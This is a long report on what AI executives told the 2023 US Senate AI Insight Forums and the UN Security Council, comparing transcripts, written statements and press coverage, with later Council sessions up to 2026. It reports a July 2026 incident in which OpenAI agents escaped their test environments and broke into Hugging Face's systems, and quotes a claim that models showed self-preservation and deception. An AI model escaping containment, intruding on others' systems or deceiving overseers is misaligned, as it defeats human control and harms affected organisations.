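# The 2023 Senate AI Insight Forums and the July 2023 UN Security Council briefing: what AI executives said and what record remains

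## What the two settings were and what record each left

In 2023, founders and chief executives of several AI companies spoke to governments about the dangers of their technology. OpenAI's ChatGPT had reached 100 million users within two months of its release, and officials wanted to hear from the people responsible for such systems. Some executives testified before committees of the US Congress, as is usual, while others spoke in two new settings. On 18 July, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, addressed the UN Security Council at its first formal meeting on AI. Between 13 September and 6 December, four US senators held nine invitation-only sessions called the AI Insight Forums. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the heads of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia attended the first, in Washington.

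Clark also attended the Washington session, eight weeks after the Security Council meeting. The United Nations published the full text of Clark's speech to the Council and put the video online. Nobody has published a transcript of the Washington session, so the only record of what Clark said there is what people chose to repeat.

*Catastrophic risk* is the risk that AI causes harm on a very large scale, either through misuse, such as someone using a system to design a biological weapon, or through the system's own actions. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. An *oath* is a formal promise to tell the truth. A witness who takes one before a congressional committee gives sworn testimony and can be charged with perjury for a knowing and material falsehood. Committees may swear in their witnesses but don't have to.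 The *hearing record*, which the committee publishes afterwards, contains the transcript, the witnesses' prepared testimony and, often, their answers to written questions that members sent later.

### The nine Insight Forums

Chuck Schumer, a New York Democrat who was then Senate majority leader, announced the forums on 21 June 2023 in a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank that published a transcript (CSIS 2023). He convened the sessions with the Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana and the Democrat Martin Heinrich of New Mexico. The four called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. Their May 2024 report, the Roadmap, recommends policies, lists the participants in each forum and summarises each session in a paragraph.

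Schumer argued that hearings were too slow and the wrong format for AI, Axios (2023) reported. At a hearing, witnesses read opening statements and each member then asks questions for five minutes, usually on whatever interests that member. If Congress worked through AI that way, Schumer said in remarks that MeriTalk quoted, "by the time we act, AI will have evolved into something new." Congress also had little past legislation on AI to build on. Schumer wanted experts to sit at one table and argue with each other until areas of agreement emerged, while senators and their staff listened.

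In his June speech, Schumer called committee hearings essential but insufficient on their own, and he planned for committees to write the bills once the forums had educated everyone. In *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Senate's First AI Insight Forum*, he counted at least eight AI hearings by early September. On 12 September, the day before the first forum, a Judiciary subcommittee under Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley questioned AI witnesses in public, and a full transcript is available.

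The argument about speed is a reasonable case for a round table, but not for closing it to the public, since a round table can be broadcast as easily as a hearing. Fortune (2023) reported that Schumer defended the closed format on other grounds, saying that senators needed to hear from experts in a highly technical field and that the process resembled the one behind the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidised American semiconductor manufacturing. The four senators say in the Roadmap that they wanted an "unvarnished discussion" among people who seldom talk to one another. Critics inside and outside the Senate objected to the secrecy from the start.

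Schumer's June plan had ten topics, and an early schedule placed the forums in September and October. There were ultimately nine sessions, several of them held two to a day, and they ran into December.

| Forum | Date (2023) | Official title | People listed in the Roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 September | Inaugural Forum | 31 |
| 2 | 24 October | Supporting U.S. Innovation in AI | 21 |
| 3 | 1 November | AI and the Workforce | 15 |
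| 4 | 1 November | High Impact Uses of AI | 16 |
| 5 | 8 November | Elections and Democracy | 18 |
| 6 | 8 November | Privacy and Liability | 16 |
| 7 | 29 November | Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, and Copyright | 19 |
| 8 | 6 December | Safeguarding Against AI Risks | 17 |
| 9 | 6 December | National Security | 21 |

The eighth session was about catastrophic risk, although its official title is mild. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), the most detailed public account of the series, lists it as "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Miller followed the forums from September to December for the news site Tech Policy Press and interviewed many of the participants, so the tracker is the main source for how the sessions ran.

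### How the sessions worked

The organisers chose the guests and admitted neither press nor public. All senators could come, and more than 65 did on 13 September. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event* described a plan for two three-hour sessions of guided questions and answers that day, with Schumer moderating the morning and Rounds the afternoon. The other senators were an audience. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained to reporters that the guests had a big round table to themselves while senators were there to "ask no questions" (Michigan Public, 2023). In his opening remarks, which his office released as *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, Schumer told colleagues that their job was to "listen and learn".

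Only the moderators asked questions at the first forum, on 13 September. A sceptical senator who was not moderating could not press a speaker on an evasive answer or get the exchange into a transcript, as a member can at a hearing.

The later sessions were shorter and looser. The second lasted three hours. The fourth gave sixteen people two hours, an average of at most seven and a half minutes each, and some of them told Miller that they felt rushed. The first forum's schedule allowed about sixteen minutes per guest. Participants in the fourth forum could speak more freely than witnesses at a hearing, and as a result Hoan Ton-That, chief executive of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, got a notable amount of airtime. In the Roadmap, the senators say that they acted as moderators throughout and hoped the experts would challenge each other.

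Senators' interest also fell after September. Miller names only two senators besides the hosts, Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla, who attended any part of the eighth forum, though guests and congressional staff filled more of the room than usual. For the ninth, later the same day, there were five.

For the later forums, the organisers asked participants to submit written statements of up to five pages beforehand, and the Roadmap's appendix links to most of these. The statements are not transcripts, and a participant may have said something different in the room or not raised a given point at all. The appendix links to no statements from the first forum. In their introduction, the senators promise a list of attendees and links to "their written statements" without mentioning this exception. Three people from the first forum, Alex Karp of the software company Palantir, Eric Fanning of the Aerospace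 Industries Association and Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, have statements in the appendix only because they returned for the national security session in December.

The Roadmap gives the official account of what happened on 13 September in three sentences, which attribute nothing to any named person. The hosts also released their own texts, but even Schumer's is marked "as prepared for delivery". Everything else comes from leaks and what participants told reporters.

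### Twenty-two guests or thirty-one

Press reports put the number of guests at the first forum at 22, but the Roadmap lists 31 names.

Neither is likely. VentureBeat printed the full guest list before the event, and all 22 people on it are among the Roadmap's 31. The other nine are second representatives of organisations already on the list. Five are company executives: Brad Smith of Microsoft, Kent Walker of Google, Nick Clegg of Meta, Shyam Sankar of Palantir and Patrik Gayer of Tesla. The other four came from the Center for Humane Technology, the Motion Picture Association, the civil rights group UnidosUS and Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project. Bloomberg Government reported that all 22 principals were to attend the morning session, and that after lunch at least a few of the technology executives would leave and "have their deputies fill in," which probably explains the extra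 names.

On that reading, 22 is the number of seats and 31 is the number of people who sat in them or accompanied someone who did. The official list in the Roadmap does not show who attended which half, so it does not establish whether Sundar Pichai or Walker was giving Google's view at a given moment in the afternoon. Any claim that "the chief executives agreed" on something in the afternoon is therefore uncertain.

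The lists for later forums also disagree in places. For the fourth, Miller lists Janelle Jones for the Service Employees International Union, while the Roadmap lists Alvin Velazquez. For the sixth, the tracker lists Linda Lipsen for the trial lawyers' association, while the Roadmap lists Sean Domnick. Late substitutions would explain both. The discrepancies are small, but a committee hearing would have a transcript to resolve them.

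### The Security Council meeting of 18 July 2023

The Security Council is the fifteen-member UN body with primary responsibility for international peace and security. The United Kingdom held its presidency, which rotates monthly, in July 2023, while preparing to host a summit on AI safety that autumn. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a preview by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, presented the July meeting as part of this wider British campaign.

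Barbara Woodward, the British ambassador to the UN, gave notice of the Security Council briefing four days ahead in *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative* (Woodward, 2023). She attached a concept note, the short paper in which a presidency sets out what it wants members to discuss. Much of the note concerns benefits, such as monitoring ceasefires or forecasting where refugees will flee. It also cites warnings from many leading experts that more general AI technologies, "as yet undeveloped", might endanger humanity, and it lists biosecurity, cyberattacks, disinformation and the design of weapons of mass destruction among the dangers of the newest systems. It ends with three guiding questions, including how the Council could better monitor and prevent the risk that AI worsens conflicts.

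Three people briefed the Council: António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General; Clark; and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Guterres could speak because of his office. Clark and Yi Zeng needed an invitation under rule 39 of the Council's provisional rules of procedure, which allows members to invite outsiders to give them information. People invited this way are called *briefers* and have no vote or delegation.

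The meeting ran from 10.05 a.m. to 12.15 p.m. and was chaired by James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, with Woodward chairing part of it. Guterres spoke first. Clark spoke second, about the potential for misuse of AI systems, their unpredictability, and the need for governments to be able to test them. Yi Zeng spoke next, followed by the representatives of all fifteen members. Several thanked Clark, and the Swiss delegate endorsed a point from Clark's speech. None asked Clark a direct question, and Clark did not speak again.

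Some members doubted that the Council was the right place for the subject. Brazil's representative preferred the General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat, and Russia's said the choice of the Council's chamber had not been obvious. The session was formal, open and broadcast, so anyone can check these objections. UN Web TV's video of the whole meeting, *Artificial Intelligence*, lasts two hours and nine minutes. The official transcript, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), is 23 pages long and has the document number S/PV.9381. The UN calls it a verbatim record, and it contains the speeches given in English and English translations of the others.

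The verbatim record may not be strictly word for word. The UN's press summary from the same day, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Yi Zeng as warning of "AI's utilization of human weakness", while the verbatim record has "the possibility that AI can exploit human weaknesses". Yi Zeng spoke in English, so the difference cannot come from translation. An editor probably tidied the prose. The meaning is the same, but the video, which is free to watch, is a better source for exact quotations.

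### The records side by side

The Senate forums took place behind closed doors, but the Security Council meeting was open, although people sometimes describe both as private briefings by AI executives. Neither setting involved an oath or cross-examination by sceptical members. The table compares both with a sworn committee hearing and separates the first forum from the later ones because their records differ so much.

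| | Sworn committee hearing | First forum (13 September) | Later forums (October to December) | Security Council meeting (18 July) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oath | Yes | No | No | No |
| Questions to the speaker | From committee members, usually in five-minute turns | From the moderating senators only | From the moderating senators, with freer discussion among participants | Open to members, but none questioned Clark |
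| Press | Present, unless the committee closes the session | Shut out | Shut out | Session open and broadcast |
| Transcript | Yes, in the hearing record | None | None | Yes, with full video |
| Published statement | Yes, prepared testimony | None linked for any participant | Linked for most participants | Speech printed in full in the transcript |

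## Jack Clark's speech to the Security Council in the official transcript

Clark addressed the Council by video link, and his speech takes up less than two pages of the Council's transcript. Near the start he gave members the one point he wanted them to remember, that "we cannot leave the development of artificial intelligence solely to private-sector actors." He said governments should build up their own expertise and make the development of powerful AI a task for the whole of society instead of a few firms competing in a market. Anthropic was one of those firms, so Clark was asking the Council to help check his own company as well as its rivals.

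### The argument, from Pong to regulatory capture

Clark began by describing ten years of progress in AI. A decade earlier, the English company DeepMind had published research on teaching an AI system to play old computer games such as Pong and Space Invaders. By 2023, Clark said, the same techniques were producing systems that could beat military pilots in simulated air combat, stabilise the plasma in fusion reactors and design components for semiconductors. Image-recognition software had gone from basic experiments to inspecting goods on production lines and analysing satellite pictures. Clark expected these trends to continue but gave no dates or figures for future developments.

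Clark then said that companies had developed ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's own Claude, and had the computers, data and capital to build such systems. He therefore thought they would probably keep deciding how the technology developed. He expected this to bring huge benefits but also threats to peace and security, and he traced the threats to two properties of AI systems.

One concern Clark raised was the potential for misuse. His example was that a system that helps scientists understand biology may also help somebody create a biological weapon. If both uses draw on the same knowledge, a developer cannot easily remove one and keep the other, though Clark did not say this.

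The other is unpredictability. Clark said it was as though developers were "building engines without understanding the science of combustion." After an AI system's release, people find uses for it that its developers never anticipated, including misuses. The system may also show "subtle problems" that nobody noticed during development. Clark considered this "chaotic or unpredictable behaviour" the harder problem and wanted governments to think carefully about how to hold developers accountable for it.

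Clark next asked his listeners to think of AI as a kind of human labour rather than a particular technology. This labour is "bought and sold at the speed of a computer" and gets cheaper and more capable over time. He said that anyone who can make a substitute for human labour and sell it to the world will gain influence, and that the sellers are all companies. He then asked who should have access to these artificial experts, who should be able to create and sell them, and which kinds governments should permit. He called these "huge questions" and did not answer them.

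The analogy moves the subject from safety to power. If AI is labour, a few companies could gain great political leverage even if every system they sold worked exactly as intended. The analogy also fits a little awkwardly with the rest of the speech. Clark had just described a field that belonged to one narrow class of actors, but he then said that anyone with enough money and data could now "easily create an artificial expert". He presumably meant that very few have enough money to do so.

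Clark proposed testing AI systems. People in critical jobs, from the emergency services to the military, are rigorously evaluated, and he asked why AI should be different. He was encouraged that the European Union, China, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the British organisers of the coming safety summit all stressed testing. But he said there were no standards or even best practices for testing the most advanced systems for discrimination, misuse or safety. He argued that without them, governments would find it hard to write policies that made developers more accountable, and companies would keep an "information advantage" over governments.

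Clark ended the speech by warning that governments that failed to invest in evaluation would risk regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it is supposed to regulate. They might end up, he said, "handing over the future to a narrow set of private-sector actors." He did not explain why, but the reason is presumably that officials who cannot test a system themselves have to rely on what its developer tells them, including when they write the rules.

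Clark began by calling on governments to share in the development of AI, but finished by asking them to get better at testing what companies develop. Testing would give governments a check on the companies, but the same few companies would still build AI and hold the political leverage that Clark had just described. He did not mention public laboratories, licences, legal liability or limits on computing power.

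Clark also said that any failed approach to regulation would start with "grand policy ideas" unsupported by measurements. This is a good point about rules that depend on knowing what a system can do, since nobody can enforce a ban on a dangerous capability without a way to detect it. It is less convincing for other rules, because a government can make developers report accidents or pay for the harm they cause without any advance in evaluation. Taking his remark as advice to wait for good tests would give AI companies several more years without binding rules.

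Clark disclosed almost nothing about Anthropic. He named the company once, as the maker of Claude, and did not mention any test it had run, failure it had found or commitment it had made. Readers can compare the speech with the policies Anthropic later supported, but it contains hardly any statements about the company to check for accuracy, and putting Clark under oath would not have changed that.

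### Clark's posted text and AP's headline

Clark posted his prepared text, *AI Safety and Corporate Power*, on his website and noted that his spoken version differed by about 20 words, with "no real changes of substance". The official transcript differs from the posted text by far more than 20 words. The Associated Press (AP) quoted the speech at length on the day he gave it, which helps to show who made the changes. ClickOrlando's *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted* (2023) is a full copy of the AP story.

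| Subject | Clark's posted text | Official transcript | AP's story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of testing | "the most useful thing we can work on" | "a useful thing that we can do" | "most useful", in AP's paraphrase |
| Few developers | "the inherent fragility of them being developed" | "the fragility inherent in the fact that they are being developed" | "the inherent fragility of them being developed" |
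| Accountability | "governments can keep companies accountable" | "Governments will be able to hold companies accountable" | "governments can keep companies accountable" |
| Unforeseen behaviour | "chaotic behavior" | "chaotic or unpredictable behaviour" | "chaotic or unpredictable behavior" |
| Developers' understanding | "we do not fully understand these systems" | "we do not understand its systems" | No quotation |
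| Problems after release | "subtle problems or tendencies", "which could pose risks" | "subtle problems" | No quotation |

The words "or unpredictable" appear in the transcript and AP's story but not in Clark's posted text, so Clark probably added them while speaking and AP quoted what it heard. AP's quotations on fragility and accountability match the posted text but not the transcript, most likely because the UN's editors reworded those passages.

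Most of the rewording in the transcript only tidies the grammar, but some of it makes Clark's main proposal weaker than the version the Council probably heard. In his prepared text, and by AP's account in the speech he gave, Clark ranked testing as the most useful thing to work on. In the transcript it is one useful thing among others. He also said in the posted text that it "would make sense" for governments to invest in better ways of testing. In the transcript, the policy proposals rely on testing "so that the Governments of the world can invest in the area," which is hard to follow and no longer a recommendation.

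AP did not quote the passages in which Clark had written "fully" and "tendencies". The video can show whether Clark or an editor dropped the two words, and Digital Watch's *UNSC meeting* has another transcript for comparison. Clark may not have been able to correct the official transcript because, according to its cover page, corrections should be signed by a member of "the delegation concerned", and a briefer has no delegation.

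AP's headline had an executive telling the Council that "big tech can't be trusted to guarantee AI safety", but Clark did not say this. The phrase "big tech" is not in the speech, and the word "trust" occurs once, where Clark says that good evaluation will let companies "earn the trust of the world". The headline has some basis, because if development cannot be left to companies, and companies know more about their systems than governments do, governments should not simply take the companies' word. But Clark was criticising an arrangement that included Anthropic, and AP's headline presented this as an insider's accusation against other companies.

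The full AP story makes up for much of this by quoting Clark fairly and at length. It also reports sceptics' view that regulation could favour rich early movers such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, because smaller rivals could not afford to comply. Lederer's (2023) shorter version, *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted*, ends with Clark's call for testing, so its readers got the accusation without the passages on earning trust and regulatory capture. ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* opened with China's warning about a "runaway horse" and the American warning about censorship, so people who read only the top of the story may not have learned about Clark.

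### How far Clark went on loss of control

Clark's speech does not contain the words "control", "catastrophic", "existential" or "extinction". He did raise a catastrophic risk from misuse, namely biological weapons. His strongest descriptions of harm from a system's own actions were "chaotic or unpredictable behaviour" and "subtle problems" that appear after release.

Those phrases are broad enough to cover a chatbot that occasionally recommends the wrong dose of a medicine. That is a subtle problem that its developer missed, but the developer can withdraw the chatbot the same afternoon. Clark never suggested that a developer might be unable to withdraw a system. The word "tendencies" in the posted text comes slightly closer to describing loss of control, because a tendency is something a system is disposed to do, but citing the speech as a warning to the Security Council about loss of control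 would still be a stretch.

The labour analogy also points away from it. Labour that companies buy and sell remains under somebody's direction, and Clark worried about who that would be. In the worst outcome he described, a few companies control the future. His preface to the posted text suggests that he chose this emphasis. He wrote that many people in the field ranked safety above the concentration of power as a concern, and that he saw the two as linked. He thought a world that had fully solved safety but left AI development centralised might become so unstable that the safety mattered little. He acknowledged that this view was somewhat controversial.

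The next speaker, Yi Zeng, did raise extinction. Giving what he called a personal view, he said that both near-term and long-term AI carried "a risk of causing human extinction". His near-term reason was that people had not found a way to protect themselves from AI that exploits human weaknesses, and that such a system would not even know what humans, life and death are. For the long term, he said that nobody had given a superintelligence "any practical reasons why it should protect humankind", and that finding a solution might take decades.

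Yi Zeng had just told the Council that existing AI, including generative AI, consisted of information-processing tools with no real understanding. He argued that a system without understanding cannot act as a responsible agent, so people should never let it make decisions for them, least of all about nuclear weapons. He also wanted AI kept out of negotiations between countries because it might amplify deception and distrust. He did not explain how a system would get from exploiting human weaknesses to killing everyone. He proposed a Security Council working group on near-term and long-term challenges, in which experts might agree more easily than diplomats.

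Guterres had raised existential risk before either of them, citing the creators of generative AI, whom he did not name. He said they had themselves warned that "potentially catastrophic and existential risks lie ahead". He added that doing nothing about such risks would be a failure of duty to present and future generations. Clark, who spoke next, was the only person at the meeting from a company that makes such systems, and he neither repeated nor disowned the warning.

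Guterres was more specific than Clark about institutions. He welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI, modelled on organisations such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, and announced an advisory board that would report by the end of the year. He also called for a binding treaty by 2026 against lethal autonomous weapons that function without human control. Clark took no position on any of these measures.

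### What the fifteen members said in reply

Three of the fifteen members seriously discussed loss of control or existential risk. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister, Mr Gonçalves, said that people feared the technology "may no longer be safely controllable" and that this caution was warranted. He said some models already had capabilities beyond their creators' understanding and control. He proposed a treaty to govern and monitor AI if credible evidence of an existential risk emerged, but did not say who would judge the evidence. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, wanted to stop AI from "running away from us like a wild horse" and ensure people could always "press the pause button at critical moments". Ecuador's ambassador, Mr Pérez Loose, raised what researchers call the alignment problem, which he described as ensuring that AI's discoveries "will serve us rather than destroy us". None of the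 three attributed these concerns to a briefer.

Two more speakers came near the subject. Albania's ambassador mentioned that "some, more alarmist" people had warned of risks to civilisation, but did not elaborate. Japan's minister said that human beings should control AI, "not the other way around", in a passage about democratic values and the rule of law. Several members, including Brazil and Ghana, called for human control over weapons, which is a different matter because an army can let a machine decide when to fire and still be able to switch it off at any time.

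Seven members spoke about companies, some only in passing. The British and American speakers treated them mainly as partners. The United States cited a White House meeting on 4 May at which President Biden had reminded AI companies of their responsibilities. Ghana wanted a dialogue that went beyond governments, because so much of the work happened in private firms and universities. Mozambique asked companies to act ethically, and Switzerland wanted clear accountability for companies, governments and individuals. Zhang asked for more. He said leading technology companies should make clear who was responsible, set up ways to hold them to account and avoid developing technologies that might have serious negative consequences.

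Russia's representative, Mr Polyanskiy, addressed the subject at greatest length. He spent much of his speech attacking the West, and accused American intelligence services of interfering in technology companies and Meta of permitting posts that called for killing Russians. He then complained, much as Clark had, that digital technology was concentrating economic power in a small group of people and companies, and that governments had consistently lagged behind the private sector that developed it. "That trend must be reversed," he said, but he wanted each state to do this through its own laws and opposed any supranational body to oversee AI.

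Polyanskiy was also the member who most doubted that the Council should be holding the meeting. He concluded from the briefings that AI was at an early stage and that far more was unknown than known about it. He thought the British concept note listed disparate trends but gave no concrete argument linking them to international peace and security. Experts, he believed, would need years to determine the risks. Specialised bodies were already discussing autonomous weapons and the security of information technology, and he thought it counterproductive to duplicate their work.

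To support this, Polyanskiy told the Council that he had asked an AI system whether AI was a threat to peace and security, and that it agreed with him. In the answer he read out, the system first acknowledged that AI "can pose certain threats", then mentioned cyberweapons, weapons that use force without human involvement, and disinformation. The answer supported the British position better than his own. Brazil gave a more careful argument for preferring the General Assembly. Its representative said that people had developed AI mostly for civilian purposes, so the Council should avoid treating it primarily as a security matter. Ghana also thought that the whole UN membership should settle the principles.

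Clark's proposal on testing got little response. Zhang called for evaluation over the entire life cycle of AI, the American delegate mentioned voluntary guidelines for managing risk, and Polyanskiy said developers should regularly assess the risks. Nobody offered to fund or establish a body to test systems independently. Seven members thanked Clark by name, but only the Swiss delegate, Mrs Baeriswyl, connected a proposal to his speech, saying he had made very clear the need for a framework shared by governments, businesses and others. This was a generous reading, since Clark had asked for a shared endeavour and for evaluations, and especially given his remark about grand policy ideas.

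No one asked Clark a question. A delegate could have followed up on his speech by asking whether Anthropic had tested Claude for help with biological weapons and what it had found, and the answer would now be in the official record. Members gave statements instead, and several mentioned chatbots. Brazil's representative said ChatGPT had written his opening paragraph, and Gonçalves said only humans had written his.

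### Later Council sessions on AI

The Council has discussed AI several times since. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists a meeting that the United States convened in December 2024 as the second formal one on AI. Members have also discussed AI in Arria-formula meetings, which are informal and leave no verbatim record. Albania and the United Arab Emirates held one on AI and disinformation in December 2023, and Greece, France and South Korea held another in April 2025.

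Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, chaired the meeting of 19 December 2024, according to Digital Watch's *9821st meeting*. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, briefed members along with Guterres. The official transcript is the UN Security Council's *S/PV.9821* (2024). The UN has also put online a transcript made by speech-recognition software, which it labels unofficial. A similar transcript of Clark's speech would have been useful because, although such transcripts contain recognition errors, no editor has corrected the speakers' grammar.

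South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, was due to chair an open debate on 24 September 2025. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) listed three expected briefers, none from an AI company: Guterres, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Yejin Choi of Stanford.

Company leaders returned a year later, on 23 September 2026, when France, which held the presidency, convened a meeting on "Artificial Intelligence and International Security". Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software for other developers, briefed the meeting. The fourth briefer, Bengio, did not run a company and was by then co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises what each of them said.

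Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that this was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France answered the objection Russia raised in 2023. It argued, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), that AI falls within the Council's remit because it spreads expertise that people can use for cyberattacks or for biological and chemical weapons.

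This time the executives spoke openly about loss of control. Altman told the Council, "We could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Amodei said that AI, if managed poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". Xinhua reported that he named misuse and loss of control as the two major risks, whereas Clark had named misuse and unpredictability. Amodei also asked for common global standards for testing models for both risks, three years after Clark had told the Council that no standards existed.

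Stanciuc reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from their test environments and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Two of the Council's briefers, Altman and Delangue, headed the company responsible and the company attacked. Delangue said that after such incidents developers should share full records of what their agents did, and he warned against letting frightening stories about AI drive policy.

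Bengio criticized the companies most bluntly, saying that they "admit their products pose catastrophic risks, yet offer no convincing technical solutions". He also rejected their argument that competition traps them, saying that their own choices had produced the race and that they could slow down.

Members disagreed about what to do. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that the executives were telling governments that preventing disaster "cannot be left to them", which is close to Clark's main point in 2023. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to pause development or create new structures of global governance. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a Chinese-language report for Xinhua, says that Russia's deputy representative put human control over AI first but wanted each state to decide on its own controls.

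Five days afterwards, PBS News published an AP report, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), in which experts and former government evaluators questioned the companies' motives. They thought that Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety protocols. Clark had warned the Council of much the same danger, regulatory capture. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported that the Council took up AI again on 24 November 2026, in a session on drones and AI in warfare, where Guterres said that "killer robots must have no place in our future".

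A Council member can question a briefer in its own statement, and the president can give the briefer the floor again to answer. Members had that opportunity with Altman, Amodei and Delangue, as with Clark. The accounts by Xinhua and by Borenstein and Peltz describe speeches and responses to them, but no exchange in which a member questioned an executive and got an answer.

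## The written statements AI companies filed with the Senate forums

Clark's speech to the Security Council survives as a draft, a transcript and a video, but AI companies left little more than drafts from the Senate forums. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group linked 140 written statements in the appendix to the Roadmap. The table gives the number for each forum, and its last column shows which of five large AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have a statement among them.

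| Forum | Participants listed | Statements linked | Participants without one | Large developers with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inaugural | 31 | 0 | All | None |
| 2. Innovation | 21 | 20 | Tyler Cowen | None |
| 3. Workforce | 15 | 14 | Claude Cummings | Microsoft |
| 4. High-impact uses | 16 | 16 | None | Google |
| 5. Elections | 18 | 18 | None | Google, Meta, Microsoft |
| 6. Privacy and liability | 16 | 16 | None | None |
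| 7. Transparency and copyright | 19 | 19 | None | None |
| 8. AI risks | 17 | 16 | Amanda Ballantyne | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| 9. National security | 21 | 21 | None | Microsoft |
| Total | 174 | 140 | 34 | |

The archive for the eight later forums has statements from all but three of the 143 listed participants. The three are Cowen, an economist at George Mason University; Cummings, president of the Communications Workers of America; and Ballantyne of the trade union federation AFL-CIO, who did file a statement for the second forum. None of the three worked for an AI company.

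All five large developers sent leaders to the first forum. After that, OpenAI and Anthropic each filed one statement, both for the eighth forum, which covered catastrophic risk. Google, Meta and Microsoft sent nobody to that session.

At least one person wrote a statement for the first forum, despite the count of zero. *Written Statement of Janet Murguía* (Murguía, 2023) is by the president of the Latino civil rights group UnidosUS. Its cover page is dated 13 September and has the words "Presented at" above the forum's name. The senators probably received the statement but did not link to it. The Roadmap has no trace of any statements that chief executives may have sent.

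Meta published its chief executive's opening remarks, marked "as prepared for delivery", as *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum* (2023). Zuckerberg named safety and access as the two defining issues for AI. On safety, he listed things Meta already did, such as publishing its research and *red-teaming* its Llama 2 model (deliberately trying to make it misbehave to find its faults). He spent most of the speech defending Meta's practice of releasing models openly for anyone to download and modify. He argued that the standard the world uses should be American, that Meta could build in safeguards, that more people would find flaws in open software, and that small businesses would benefit.

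Zuckerberg came closest to discussing catastrophic risk near the end of his statement, when he said Meta would "reconsider this approach" if AI systems "get close to the level of superintelligence". He did not say how Meta would recognise that point or what danger would justify the change. The promise covers only future releases, because a company cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

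### Anthropic's statement for the eighth forum

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and one of its founders, wrote the company's *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* (2023). His main reason for concern was scaling, the practice of improving AI systems by making them larger. He wrote that in the mid-2010s larger systems were found to be consistently smarter, and that the computing power used to train the largest was growing tenfold a year. In 2019 several of Anthropic's future founders developed *scaling laws*, which predict how much a model will improve as its size and training data increase.

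Kaplan expected the trend to continue because training a leading system still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider, so companies could spend much more. He added in a footnote that spending, hardware and algorithms were all improving exponentially, and that the gains multiply. For example, if a company doubled its spending in a year when chips came to provide 1.5 times as much computing per dollar and algorithms became twice as efficient, its effective computing power would grow sixfold.

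A senator could usefully have asked about Kaplan's figure of tenfold annual growth. *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023), prepared for the same session, cites a 100-million-fold increase since 2012 in the computing budgets of the largest projects. That is a little over fivefold a year, whereas tenfold annual growth over the same eleven years would have meant a hundred-billion-fold increase. Both figures could be right, since Kaplan was describing what researchers saw in the 2010s, but growth must then have been much slower in other years.

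Kaplan drew two worries from this trend, which he called "commonsense". The first was that it may be "tricky" to build safe, reliable and steerable systems once they are nearly as intelligent, and as aware of their surroundings, as the people designing them. The second was that rapid progress would be very disruptive, changing employment, economies and the balance of power within and between countries. Clark had discussed the second worry at length before the Security Council but barely mentioned the first.

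Kaplan also offered reassurance, writing twice that Anthropic did not believe existing systems posed "an imminent concern". He noted that almost everyone who had ever claimed to be working on one of the biggest developments in history had been wrong, and acknowledged that making AI safe might turn out to be easy. But in his list of research projects, he wrote that language models had already shown "surprising emergent behaviors, from creativity to self-preservation to deception". These remarks are compatible, since a weak system that tries to deceive people can't do much damage. Kaplan gave no examples of the emergent behaviors and did not say whether Claude was one of the models.

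Kaplan also defended Anthropic's decision to build powerful models. The most serious safety problems might appear only in systems near human level, he argued, so researchers have to work with such systems to find them. He conceded that this could speed up the release of dangerous technology and called it a difficult trade-off. The argument is reasonable, but it supports what Anthropic needed to do anyway to compete commercially, so it needs more proof than he gave.

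Kaplan's research list has six parts:

- *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out what a neural network is computing, as an engineer might take apart an unfamiliar program. Anthropic hoped eventually to audit models this way. Kaplan called it a very difficult problem, though he thought it could be solved.
- *Scalable oversight* uses AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, because people cannot supply enough good feedback themselves. Kaplan wrote that the existing techniques needed much more work before they would be reliable for human-level systems.
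- *Process-oriented learning* rewards a system for mastering individual steps and not for reaching a final result.
- Research on generalisation traces a model's outputs back to its training data.
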